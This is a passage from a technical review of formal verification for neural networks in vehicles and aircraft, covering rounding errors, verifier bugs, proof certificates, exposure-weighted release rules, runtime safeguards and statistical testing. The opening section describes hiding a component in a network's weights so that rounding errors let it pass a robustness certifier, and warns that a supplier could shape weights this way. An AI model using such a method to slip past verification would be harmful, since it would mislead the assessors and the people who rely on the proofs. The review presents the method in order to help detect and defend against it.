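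Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a component by accident, but hiding one deliberately is easy. Murray added a large constant to one layer and subtracted its effect in the next, which leaves the function almost unchanged but magnifies the rounding errors about a millionfold. The accuracy of the altered digit classifier fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust, but an attack at the standard size of change refuted 24 of those verdicts. After similar alterations to a classifier of small colour photographs, the attack refuted 370 verdicts, or 7.9 per cent.

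The danger depends a good deal on who supplied the network. A manufacturer verifying its own network has little reason to plant a fault that would force a recall. But if a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier, or an authority accepts one because of its proofs, an attacker can shape the weights to get past the verifier, as Jia and Rinard warn.

### Quantisation, conversion and hardware

Rounding is the smallest change made to a network between the laboratory and the vehicle. Quantisation stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, as small whole numbers so that the network runs faster on a cheaper chip. With steps of 1/128, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 53/128, or about 0.4141. The error is at most 1/256 per weight, but a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of size 1 could be wrong by almost 4. In practice most of these errors cancel, but the quantised network is still a different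 function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

Conversion can also change the network. Developers typically train it in one software framework, export it to an exchange format such as ONNX (which the annual contest uses), and compile that file for the chip. The compiler may merge several operations into one or choose a faster method of convolution. Some systems also replace extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory on paper to cover this replacement but leaves merged operations and chip-specific code to future work.

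Sometimes developers alter the network even earlier, to suit the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe two cases from the 2026 contest. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark replaced one kind of normalisation with another that is easier to analyse. In the other case, the designers started from a database index made of several small networks and a switch that chose between them. Verifiers could not easily handle the switch, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the whole arrangement. This is reasonable in a contest, but if a manufacturer verified the altered network and shipped the original, the proof would not apply to its product.

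#### Verifying the quantised network

The most direct remedy is to verify the network in its final form. This has an advantage for a quantised network, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. Jia and Rinard, as well as Szász and colleagues, suggest whole-number arithmetic as a way around the problem.

Verification tools have difficulty with rounding after each layer because it turns the straight lines they rely on into staircases with many steps. Another approach is to translate the network into C code and use a general software verifier that models the computer's arithmetic exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 such programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, with known answers to test the verifiers against. Software verifiers are still limited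 to small networks. Murray notes that they solve few problems even on a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters.

A developer can instead verify the original and prove that the quantised version never differs from it by more than a set amount. This proof doesn't cover rounding errors, because existing methods assume both versions run in exact arithmetic.

#### Fixing the arithmetic

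The problem is much easier if the computer always adds numbers in the same known order and at the same precision. The problem arises in sums, and for these Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the computer's actual output if the verifier uses the same order and rounds the bounds outwards. Without a fixed order, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard. They expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the computer.

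An onboard computer that runs one network all day is probably easier to fix in this way than a shared server. The manufacturer would give up some speed, and any update to the libraries or the chip could invalidate the proofs.

#### Allowing an error margin

The third option is to require the property to hold with a margin. For a classifier, the usual check is that the winning score leads by more than the permitted input changes could remove. Murray also subtracts from that lead a bound on how far rounding could move the scores for any input in the range. Suppose the lead is 0.30 and input changes could remove 0.25. The network passes if rounding could remove another 0.02, but not if it could remove 0.06.

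The table shows what this costs in single precision. Each figure is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust:

| Images | Rounding ignored | With error margin | Margin tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
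| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The method in the last column measures the rounding errors with a 64-bit run of the same network instead of assuming the worst case. The certifier rejected every known false proof, including those for the tampered networks.

The margin reduces certified robustness slightly on four of the five tasks and a lot on the colour photographs. Rounding errors grow with the overall size of the input, and the photographs are large compared with the changes that the proof permits. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class character network has the same layout and loses less than one percentage point. A vehicle's camera produces far larger images, so the reduction there would probably be greater still. The margin caused no reduction in double precision,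 but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not prove robustness for any image.

GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, does worse on the photographs. Its share fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent in single precision, even though Murray's setup undercounts the rounding.

Most leading verifiers make no such allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV and Marabou (the successor to Reluplex) as assuming exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT protects its own calculations from rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Most of the contest proofs described earlier are therefore proofs about mathematical functions, and anyone relying on them for a product would first have to add one of these remedies.

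### Wrong answers from verifiers

So far the verifier has done its job correctly and the gap lies in the arithmetic. Verifiers are also large programs with bugs of their own. For the main track of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
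| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These counts combine false proofs, which are dangerous, with reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, which only waste an engineer's time. Agate is an unfinished tool by a single developer, who blames its errors on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Most of its 955 errors are therefore probably of the second kind. The published totals do not separate the two kinds for NeuralSAT and nnenum.

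#### Checking counterexamples

The contests even had to correct how they checked counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance on the conditions in the specification, which in effect enlarged the set of permitted inputs. In the steering example, the inputs range from −1 to 1 and the output never exceeds 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x₂ = 1.0001, get an output of 2.0002, and report a violation of a property that another tool had correctly proved.

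In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly. They ran each through a single fixed version of the ONNX software on an ordinary processor and checked the output. If the output broke the property, the tool that found the counterexample received full points, and any tool that had reported "proved" lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise the other tools.

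Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system. A manufacturer can avoid this ambiguity by using the computer it ships as the reference.

#### Problems with known answers

False proofs are harder to catch. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the result from the tool that has a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof counts as correct.

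SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports the property as proved, although this search can miss violations. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. The contest nevertheless credits it with 204 proved properties and only two incorrect results. SobolBox has not proved any of those 204 properties, though most of them may well be true.

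Some benchmarks can expose tools that report false proofs because their answers are known in advance. In the set built from 3-SAT puzzles, 50 puzzles have a solution and 50 have none, so the right verdict for each network is certain. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples, and its designers also kept violations in about 18 per cent of the problems in one of their image benchmarks for the same purpose. The organisers are considering using known answers to settle disputes in future contests.

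### Vibecheck and trust in how a tool was made

The AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the verifier Vibecheck under the direction of two developers. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, while nnenum, an older verifier whose team includes both developers, had 58.

This result complicates judging a tool by how its developers built it. Tool qualification in aviation, for example, depends partly on evidence that developers wrote down requirements, reviewed the code and traced one to the other. A program that an AI system wrote in two months is unlikely to have much of that evidence, yet it gave fewer wrong answers than several tools backed by years of published research.

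The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It would put Vibecheck's error rate below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if the 1,947 proofs were independent trials and the organisers noticed every false one. The organisers notice a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the proofs are not independent, because a mistake in handling one operation affects every network that uses it. Many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so the developers could test against them. A manufacturer's network might use an operation that none of the benchmarks contain.

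Murray offers a better model for using AI-written work. AI systems also helped develop the proofs behind that certifier, but they did so in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. If the checker is reliable, it matters little who wrote the steps. Murray audited what Rocq cannot check: the definitions, the assumptions, and whether the theorems state what they should. The certifier used in the experiments is separate Python code that nobody has verified. Murray tested it against an earlier, formally verified certifier, and its real-arithmetic results matched exactly on three networks.

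### Proof certificates

A counterexample comes with its own evidence, but a verdict of "proved" normally comes with none, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They say a modern verifier has more than 20,000 lines of code. Verifying a mature one directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A proof certificate makes this unnecessary by recording the verifier's reasoning for an individual verdict, so that a simpler, separate program can check it.

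#### What a certificate contains

The steering example has a very short certificate. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and its equations are

y = h₁ − h₂ + 3, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 3.

To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, the verifier assumes that some input makes y greater than 2.5 and derives a contradiction. The certificate records one split, on whether h₁ is on or off, and a list of multipliers for each case. A full certificate would also record that the right-hand side of the last equation is never below 1, which is why that equation has no ReLU.

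If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + x₂. The multipliers are 1, 1 and −1, so the checker adds the first two equations and subtracts the third, with each equation rearranged to equal zero:

(y − h₁ + h₂ − 3) + (h₁ − x₁ − x₂) − (h₂ − x₁ + x₂ − 3) = y − 2x₂

This must be zero, but it is above 0.5 because y is above 2.5 and 2x₂ is at most 2, which is a contradiction. If h₁ is off, it equals zero, and the same multipliers give y + x₁ − x₂ = 0. The left-hand side is again above 0.5. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property is true.

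A verifier may need hours to find the right splits and multipliers for a real network. The checker only has to confirm that the certificate starts from the original question, that every split covers both cases, and that the sums at the end of each branch produce a contradiction. The checker never has to divide, which helps limit rounding errors.

#### How well certificates work

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof certificates to Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million branch ends. The checker rejected 77 of these, spread over 16 properties. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, but some of its recorded reasoning was wrong, probably because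 of rounding.

The checker also needs to be trustworthy, but Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, so that they could prove facts about the checker. The Imandra version is much slower. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a problem and write the certificate, its own checker took 0.05 seconds, and the Imandra checker took 106 seconds. That is tolerable for a few hundred important properties before a release, but not for 10,000 test images. The published version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), reports a full proof that the checker is correct.

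The other obstacle is the size of the certificate, which has to record every split. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the size by between 37 and 82 per cent. But some true properties probably have no short certificate. If they all did, NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, would be the same.

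Certificates were at first tied to Marabou, which is not among the fastest verifiers. Duong and colleagues designed a format that works with many verifiers and a checker whose algorithm they proved correct. They report that the checker is much faster than earlier ones. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the contest.

#### What certificates leave uncovered

Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording its proof, so a bug in the simplification can produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. A bug in any program that translates the network file or the specification for the verifier can do the same. Isac and colleagues also switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proof steps. If a manufacturer did this, some proofs might no longer finish in time.

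These certificates also describe the network in exact arithmetic. The verifiers that missed the hidden components in the digit classifier could have produced valid certificates for it, because the mathematical function was robust. A manufacturer would therefore need a certificate to guard against bugs in the verifier, and also either a quantised model, fixed arithmetic or an error margin to make the proof apply to the chip.

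## Deciding to accept, restrict or reject a network

The fifth premise is that decision-makers can turn verdicts into a sensible release rule. On a realistic specification, a verifier usually returns a mix of proofs, counterexamples and unknowns. Whether that mix justifies release depends on how often the vehicle will meet the inputs each verdict covers, how much harm a wrong output would do there, and what else in the vehicle could prevent that harm.

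### What each verdict supports

A verdict of "proved" applies only to the inputs and output condition in the specification. The ACAS Xu proof about oncoming intruders, for instance, holds only between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. An assessor should therefore expect the safety documents to repeat the input ranges and output condition next to each proof, rather than just say "the network avoids oncoming aircraft".

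A narrow property can still be useful if it excludes the worst mistake. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe targeted robustness, which rules out one wrong answer and tolerates the others. Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. An engineer can try to prove that the network never labels an input near a "fast" example as "slow", while allowing "medium". This property is more likely to hold than ordinary robustness because it rules out fewer labels.

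When a verifier returns "violated", engineers need to reproduce the counterexample on the computer the system ships with. They then need to find out whether the input can occur, how severe the result would be, and whether retraining can remove the fault without breaking other properties.

Experts can misjudge whether an input matters. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes a tool that groups similar inputs and checks whether the network gives the whole group the same answer. For one ACAS Xu network, the developers advised that a counterexample was likely to be realistic only if it had the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Experts then judged the counterexamples to be border cases, "not considered interesting or crucial enough". They may have been right about each advisory taken alone, but the collisions that Bak and Tran later found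 in the prototype came from long series of advisories that each looked harmless. An engineer should therefore simulate the closed loop from a counterexample before dismissing it.

The severity of a network's error depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that recognises road signs. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it recognises a sign that applies only to traffic leaving the motorway but misjudges the sign's position, the car may stop on the main carriageway. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a milder error, in which a network stops detecting a pedestrian for a few frames. Tracking software can ignore the gap, because people do not vanish. A counterexample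 in a single frame is therefore much more serious if the network also fails on the neighbouring frames.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest retraining the network on its counterexamples. Engineers then have to verify the whole specification again, because the earlier proofs don't apply to the retrained network. Sharing counterexamples can also make verification less independent of development. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data kept from the developers, who might otherwise fix the particular samples but not the underlying weakness. Developers can safely see a counterexample if the property covers a whole region, because the new proof must cover every input in that region. If the property is local robustness around 500 chosen images, the developers could train on those images, and the verification team would need new ones for the next round.

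A verifier's result of "unknown" is not evidence of safety. The verifier may have been close to a proof or a counterexample when it stopped, and nobody can tell which. Decision-makers should count the affected inputs as possible failures unless testing or a safeguard covers them. A more lenient rule would give developers a reason to limit the verifier's running time, since doing so could turn violations into unknowns.

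### Weighting the verdicts by exposure

A conventional verifier rejects a property if it finds even one counterexample, however unlikely, as *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) points out. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues consider this standard unnecessary and unrealistic, since every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. The alternative is to divide the operating domain into regions and weight each by its exposure, the share of the network's inputs that will come from it.

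Suppose a network decides when a delivery vehicle should brake. It receives the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the wetness of the road, and it makes ten decisions a second. The figures here are invented:

| Region | Exposure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, normal gaps | 90.0% | Proved |
| Wet road, moderate speed | 9.3% | Proved |
| Wet road, high speed | 0.5% | Unknown |
| Another vehicle cuts in at close range | 0.1% | Violated |
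| Outside the domain (ice and snow) | 0.1% | None |

Every input belongs to exactly one row. The chance of a failure is therefore the sum of the chances of a failure in the proved, violated and unknown regions and outside the domain:

Pr(failure) = Pr(failure, proved) + Pr(failure, violated) + Pr(failure, unknown) + Pr(failure, outside).

The proofs make the chance of a failure in a proved region zero, provided the first four premises hold. The chance of a failure in any other region cannot exceed the chance of being in that region at all. So

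Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(violated) + Pr(unknown) + Pr(outside) = 0.1% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.7%.

The verifier proved the property for 99.3 per cent of exposure. At 36,000 decisions an hour, that still allows an average of up to 252 wrong decisions an hour. The errors might amount to 25 seconds of bad braking in every hour, or fill one whole hour in 143. Either would be unacceptable in a vehicle with no other protection.

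The 0.7 per cent is an upper limit, because a region counts as violated if it contains one counterexample, even though the network may behave well in the rest of it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that can tighten this limit. It splits the input space into boxes and adds up the probability of those where every input satisfies the property and, separately, of those where every input breaks it. It then splits the undecided boxes further, most probable first. The two totals give an upper and a lower limit on the failure probability, and these limits move closer together as the algorithm runs. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

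The method needs a known probability distribution over the inputs, in a form that lets the computer calculate the probability that an input falls in a given box. That is feasible for gaps and speeds, but nobody has such a distribution for camera images.

#### Where the exposure figures come from

An error in the exposures makes the bound as unreliable as an error in a proof would. Dong and colleagues estimate exposure from a data set and assume that the data reflect real use. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, because developers usually collect balanced data so that the network learns every category. For example, pedestrians on a motorway might make up a tenth of such a data set but appear in only a tiny share of actual driving.

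The network's behavior also affects how often it receives inputs from a violated region. If engineers measured the gaps between vehicles while people were driving, and the network brakes later than people do, the vehicle will spend more time at short gaps than the measurements indicate. An attacker can make the measurements irrelevant by producing an input from a violated region.

Inputs that are rare for one vehicle also come up regularly across a fleet. If 100,000 vehicles each drive for an hour a day and make ten decisions a second, they make 3.6 billion decisions a day. An input with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at each decision will occur three or four times a day on average, and every vehicle with the same network fails on it in the same way.

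#### How low the bound has to be

Dong and colleagues derive a target for the network from the risk tolerable for the whole system. Engineers first identify the hazards, then draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to each accident. They work down the tree to assign each component a maximum failure probability. The tolerable risk is partly a political choice. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the British principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

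A weak bound on the network's error probability can be sufficient if the fault tree shows that an accident also requires another failure. Suppose the network makes a wrong decision with probability at most 0.7%, and an accident occurs only if a separate emergency brake also fails, which happens once in a thousand activations. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is at most 0.7% × 0.1%, or seven in a million. If the brake relies on the same sensor as the network, the failures are not independent and the probabilities cannot be multiplied this way.

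### Five responses to a weak bound

The manufacturer can refine the analysis, retrain the network, narrow the permitted domain, add a safeguard, or reject the network. Continuing the invented example, the table follows three of these measures in turn:

| After this step | Violated | Unknown | Outside | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verification | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.70% |
| Splitting the unknown region | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
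| Retraining and verifying again | 0% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Adding a domain monitor | 0% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.011% |

Refinement splits the unknown region into smaller pieces and runs the verifier for longer. Here it proves the property for nine-tenths of the region and finds new counterexamples in most of the rest. The violated share rises, although the network was no safer before those counterexamples were found. The bound falls because the proved nine-tenths no longer counts towards it.

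Retraining removes the violations in this example, but the new network could easily have failed in a region where the old one had been verified.

Time spent outside the domain now accounts for most of the bound, and further verification cannot reduce that part. The manufacturer adds a monitor that detects 99 per cent of icy or snowy conditions and brings the vehicle safely to a stop. The bound falls to 0.011 per cent, which still permits four wrong decisions an hour. To lower it to one in a billion, the manufacturer would have to know the exposure of every leftover region to that accuracy, which is far beyond what ordinary driving data can show. The bound is therefore more useful for a network with an independent safeguard than for one without.

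The manufacturer could have narrowed the domain instead of working on the unknown region, for example by excluding high speeds on wet roads. If only the manual stated this limit and drivers ignored it, the 0.5 per cent would move from "unknown" to "outside" and the bound would stay at 0.7 per cent. A speed limiter linked to a wetness sensor would reduce how often cars travel fast on wet roads.

It is right to reject a network if the bound stays above the target after all practical measures, or if a realistic counterexample leads to serious harm that nothing else in the vehicle would prevent. The rejection applies only to that version of the network, and developers can use the counterexamples to identify specific faults to fix.

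### Runtime safeguards

#### Switching to a safe controller

The best-known safeguard is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor chooses between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe one. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and reports that it has since been extended to flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it was first intended to let engineers safely test new controllers and update running ones.

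The barrier certificate for braking from the section on closed loops provides a switching rule. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. The monitor leaves the network in control until the gap shrinks to 40 metres plus a margin for the monitor's own delay. The safe controller then applies the brakes, so the car stops in time however bad the network is.

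So the safety argument no longer depends on the network, which appeals strongly to manufacturers who retrain often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody had stated precisely when this independence holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it.

The braking example shows some of the assumptions. On a wet road the same car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 67 metres to stop. If it began braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at 12.6 metres per second, or about 45 kilometres an hour. The monitor also has to know the gap. If it gets the gap from the same camera network it is supposed to guard against, it will miss any vehicle the network misses.

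A second copy of the network does not help, because it has the same faults as the first. *GURU* cites experience with digital control equipment in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence against this is to build the backup differently.

#### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the network's command instead of replacing the controller. If the network commands acceleration when the barrier certificate permits only coasting, the filter makes the car coast. A verified filter comes with a proof that its corrected commands always keep the vehicle inside the safe set.

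*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) explains the drawbacks of both designs. A filter solves an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving, and can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. A Simplex system can use the network only where engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover. If that region is small, the safe controller will run much of the time. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region for a mobile robot by providing several safe controllers and working out during operation which of them applies. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. Choosing a controller took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time available for each control step.

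#### Domain monitors

A domain monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in conditions the specification covers. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light drops too low. Light is easy to measure and usually fades slowly, so the driver has time to respond, but a patch of fog is harder to detect and arrives faster.

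Monitors can also expose errors in the requirements. The case studies that Farrell and colleagues collect include a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements. The runtime monitors detected the faults engineers injected. Trials on physical hardware then showed that some requirements did not suit the real machine, although they had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

Grese and Pasareanu propose using the proved regions as guards. The vehicle checks each input and relies on the network only if the input lies in a proved region. In the delivery example, the fallback would take over for at least 0.7 per cent of the time, or 25 seconds an hour. The remaining risk would come from the fallback, the sensors, and any departure from the domain that does not show in the network's inputs.

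### The Airbus hybrid

An Airbus design for ACAS Xu applies this idea to a complete function. Neural networks need far less memory than the system's 4-gigabyte lookup tables but sometimes give different advice. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), the networks handle most situations, and an extract from the tables handles those where the networks' advice might differ from the tables'.

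The method works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the tables.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the tables can give there.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network can give only advisories from that list anywhere in the box.
4. If the verifier finds a violation or cannot decide, store the table entries for that box.
5. In flight, find the box that contains the current situation. If it is one of the stored boxes, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

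Under this decision rule, "violated" and "unknown" have the same consequence. The tables give a single advisory in 87 per cent of the boxes, so the network has to give the same advisory in those boxes.

With all five inputs free, there would be almost 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues therefore fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast, incomplete verifier processed these in about 15 minutes, and complete verifiers then took two to three days on the boxes it had left undecided. The stored exceptions for the best networks take up about 4 kilobytes according to Damour and colleagues, or 39 and 162 kilobytes according to a later paper describing the same work, while the networks take up more than 100 megabytes.

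The hybrid also depends on new assumptions. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, so slower aircraft would get similar advice, but this is not a proof. The program that finds the right box has to be correct, although engineers can develop it by conventional methods. Above all, the tables have to be right, because the hybrid would reproduce any fault in them.

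Five years later, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built open-source versions for two simplified systems, one that gives turning advice and one that gives climbing and descending advice. They did without a verifier. They ran the networks on every grid point, 2.2 million for turns and 36.5 million for climbs and descents, and stored the points where the answer was wrong:

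| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The guarantee covers only the grid points, so in flight the system rounds each situation to the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate between neighbouring points. The new system therefore matches the tables at every grid point but may give different advice in between, so somebody has to show that the rounding is safe. The versions also leave out much of the real task. The turning system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would need more than a billion points for each network.

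With this design, a poor network increases memory use but does not reduce safety, because the system uses the table wherever the network is wrong. The design works only if a complete reference already exists. No table lists the correct answer for every camera image, so a pedestrian detector cannot use this design.

### Proofs in an assurance case

A release decision has to combine proofs with test results, hazard analyses and the argument for each safeguard. An assurance case sets out how they fit together. AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-developed method for building one for learned components. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and lists 34 pieces of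 evidence that AMLAS requires.

At the verification stage, a proof supports a claim that the network meets one of its safety requirements. Besides a proof that is correct for the network, the template requires a justification that the formal properties capture the intent of the requirement, evidence that the mathematical model represents the trained network, and evidence that it represents the operating environment. The deployment stage then covers whether the hardware and software match what the developers assumed. An assessor can therefore challenge most of the premises examined so far as separate claims. However, the 2021 guidance does not develop the argument that the mathematical model is representative, which is the hardest part for a camera network.

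Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a stop-sign detector in fog, which must do as well as a highly competent human driver. A tool called DeepCert models fog as a perturbation of adjustable strength and finds the level up to which the network still classifies the verification images correctly. In their example, the detector fails the requirement above a level of 0.5. If normal operation never involves thicker fog than that, the developer can argue that the network is robust enough. The developer still has to show how thick level 0.5 fog is on a real road, and a monitor has to detect fog that exceeds it.

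The case needs to stay open to revision after release. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had missed. A proof that the system met its original specification would not have helped, because the specification did not mention that hazard.

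*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error. AMLAS's stages are harder to separate for these networks because the reward used in training also determines which situations the network experiences, and so what data it learns from.

For the Airbus hybrid, Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case with 120 elements. Their notation includes "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion might not hold. One is that agreement with the standard tables may not be enough to show that the whole system conforms, so they added simulations that compare the hybrid with the original tables in flight. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* turns the reasoning into patterns for other projects. These patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not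 fit can be dangerous.

### Choosing properties because they are easy to prove

AMLAS lets a developer support a requirement with testing, formal verification or both, as long as the developer justifies the choice. This flexibility is sensible because many requirements have no formal version, but it also allows a developer to prove whatever is easy and present the results as though they covered the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues point out, for example, that a proof of local robustness to small pixel changes is almost no evidence of how a network will perform in rain.

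The number of proofs doesn't help with this decision either. In the delivery example, the developer could split the dry-road region into 1,000 pieces and report 1,000 more proofs without covering any additional inputs.

Even exposure can mislead, because little is often at stake in the regions that are easy to verify. In the ACAS Xu tables, about 95 per cent of the advisories at ranges above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", and the fast verifier usually succeeded there. Damour and colleagues needed the slow, complete verifiers mainly where the system issues a turn advisory, and their networks were also less accurate at short range. A developer who stopped after the first 15 minutes would have had proofs for most of the airspace but few for the encounters that the system exists to handle. An assessor should therefore consider severity as well as exposure in every region without a proof.

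Damour and colleagues make a related criticism of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. They note that the properties have no explicit link to the standard for collision avoidance, and they consider them insufficient for certification. The best protection is for engineers to derive the requirements from a hazard analysis. If they also fix the list of properties before running the verifier and report every verdict, an assessor can see which hazards have no proof against them and ask what other evidence covers them.

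## What testing and statistics can establish

Testing works on a network of any size, and engineers can run the tests on the computer they will ship, so testing is the obvious alternative when a verifier cannot finish. But serious failures must be extremely rare, and showing that they are takes an enormous number of trials.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

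(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For example, 3,000 failure-free trials give an upper limit of about one failure in 1,000 trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The "95 per cent confidence" attached to this limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit.

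The usual target for the most critical functions of an aircraft is one failure in a billion hours, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) adopts the same figure for automatic emergency braking. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or about 342,000 years. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need 342 years.

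The calculation also shows that a short test establishes little. Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps with each steering network in each condition. For three laps without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the failure rate, and a network that left its lane on half of all laps would have a one in eight chance of completing three without doing so. Both figures assume that the laps were independent, but the team had set up the simulator to make laps as repeatable as possible, and three identical laps provide no more evidence than one.

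### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed for three claims, each with 95 per cent confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
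|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures during the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
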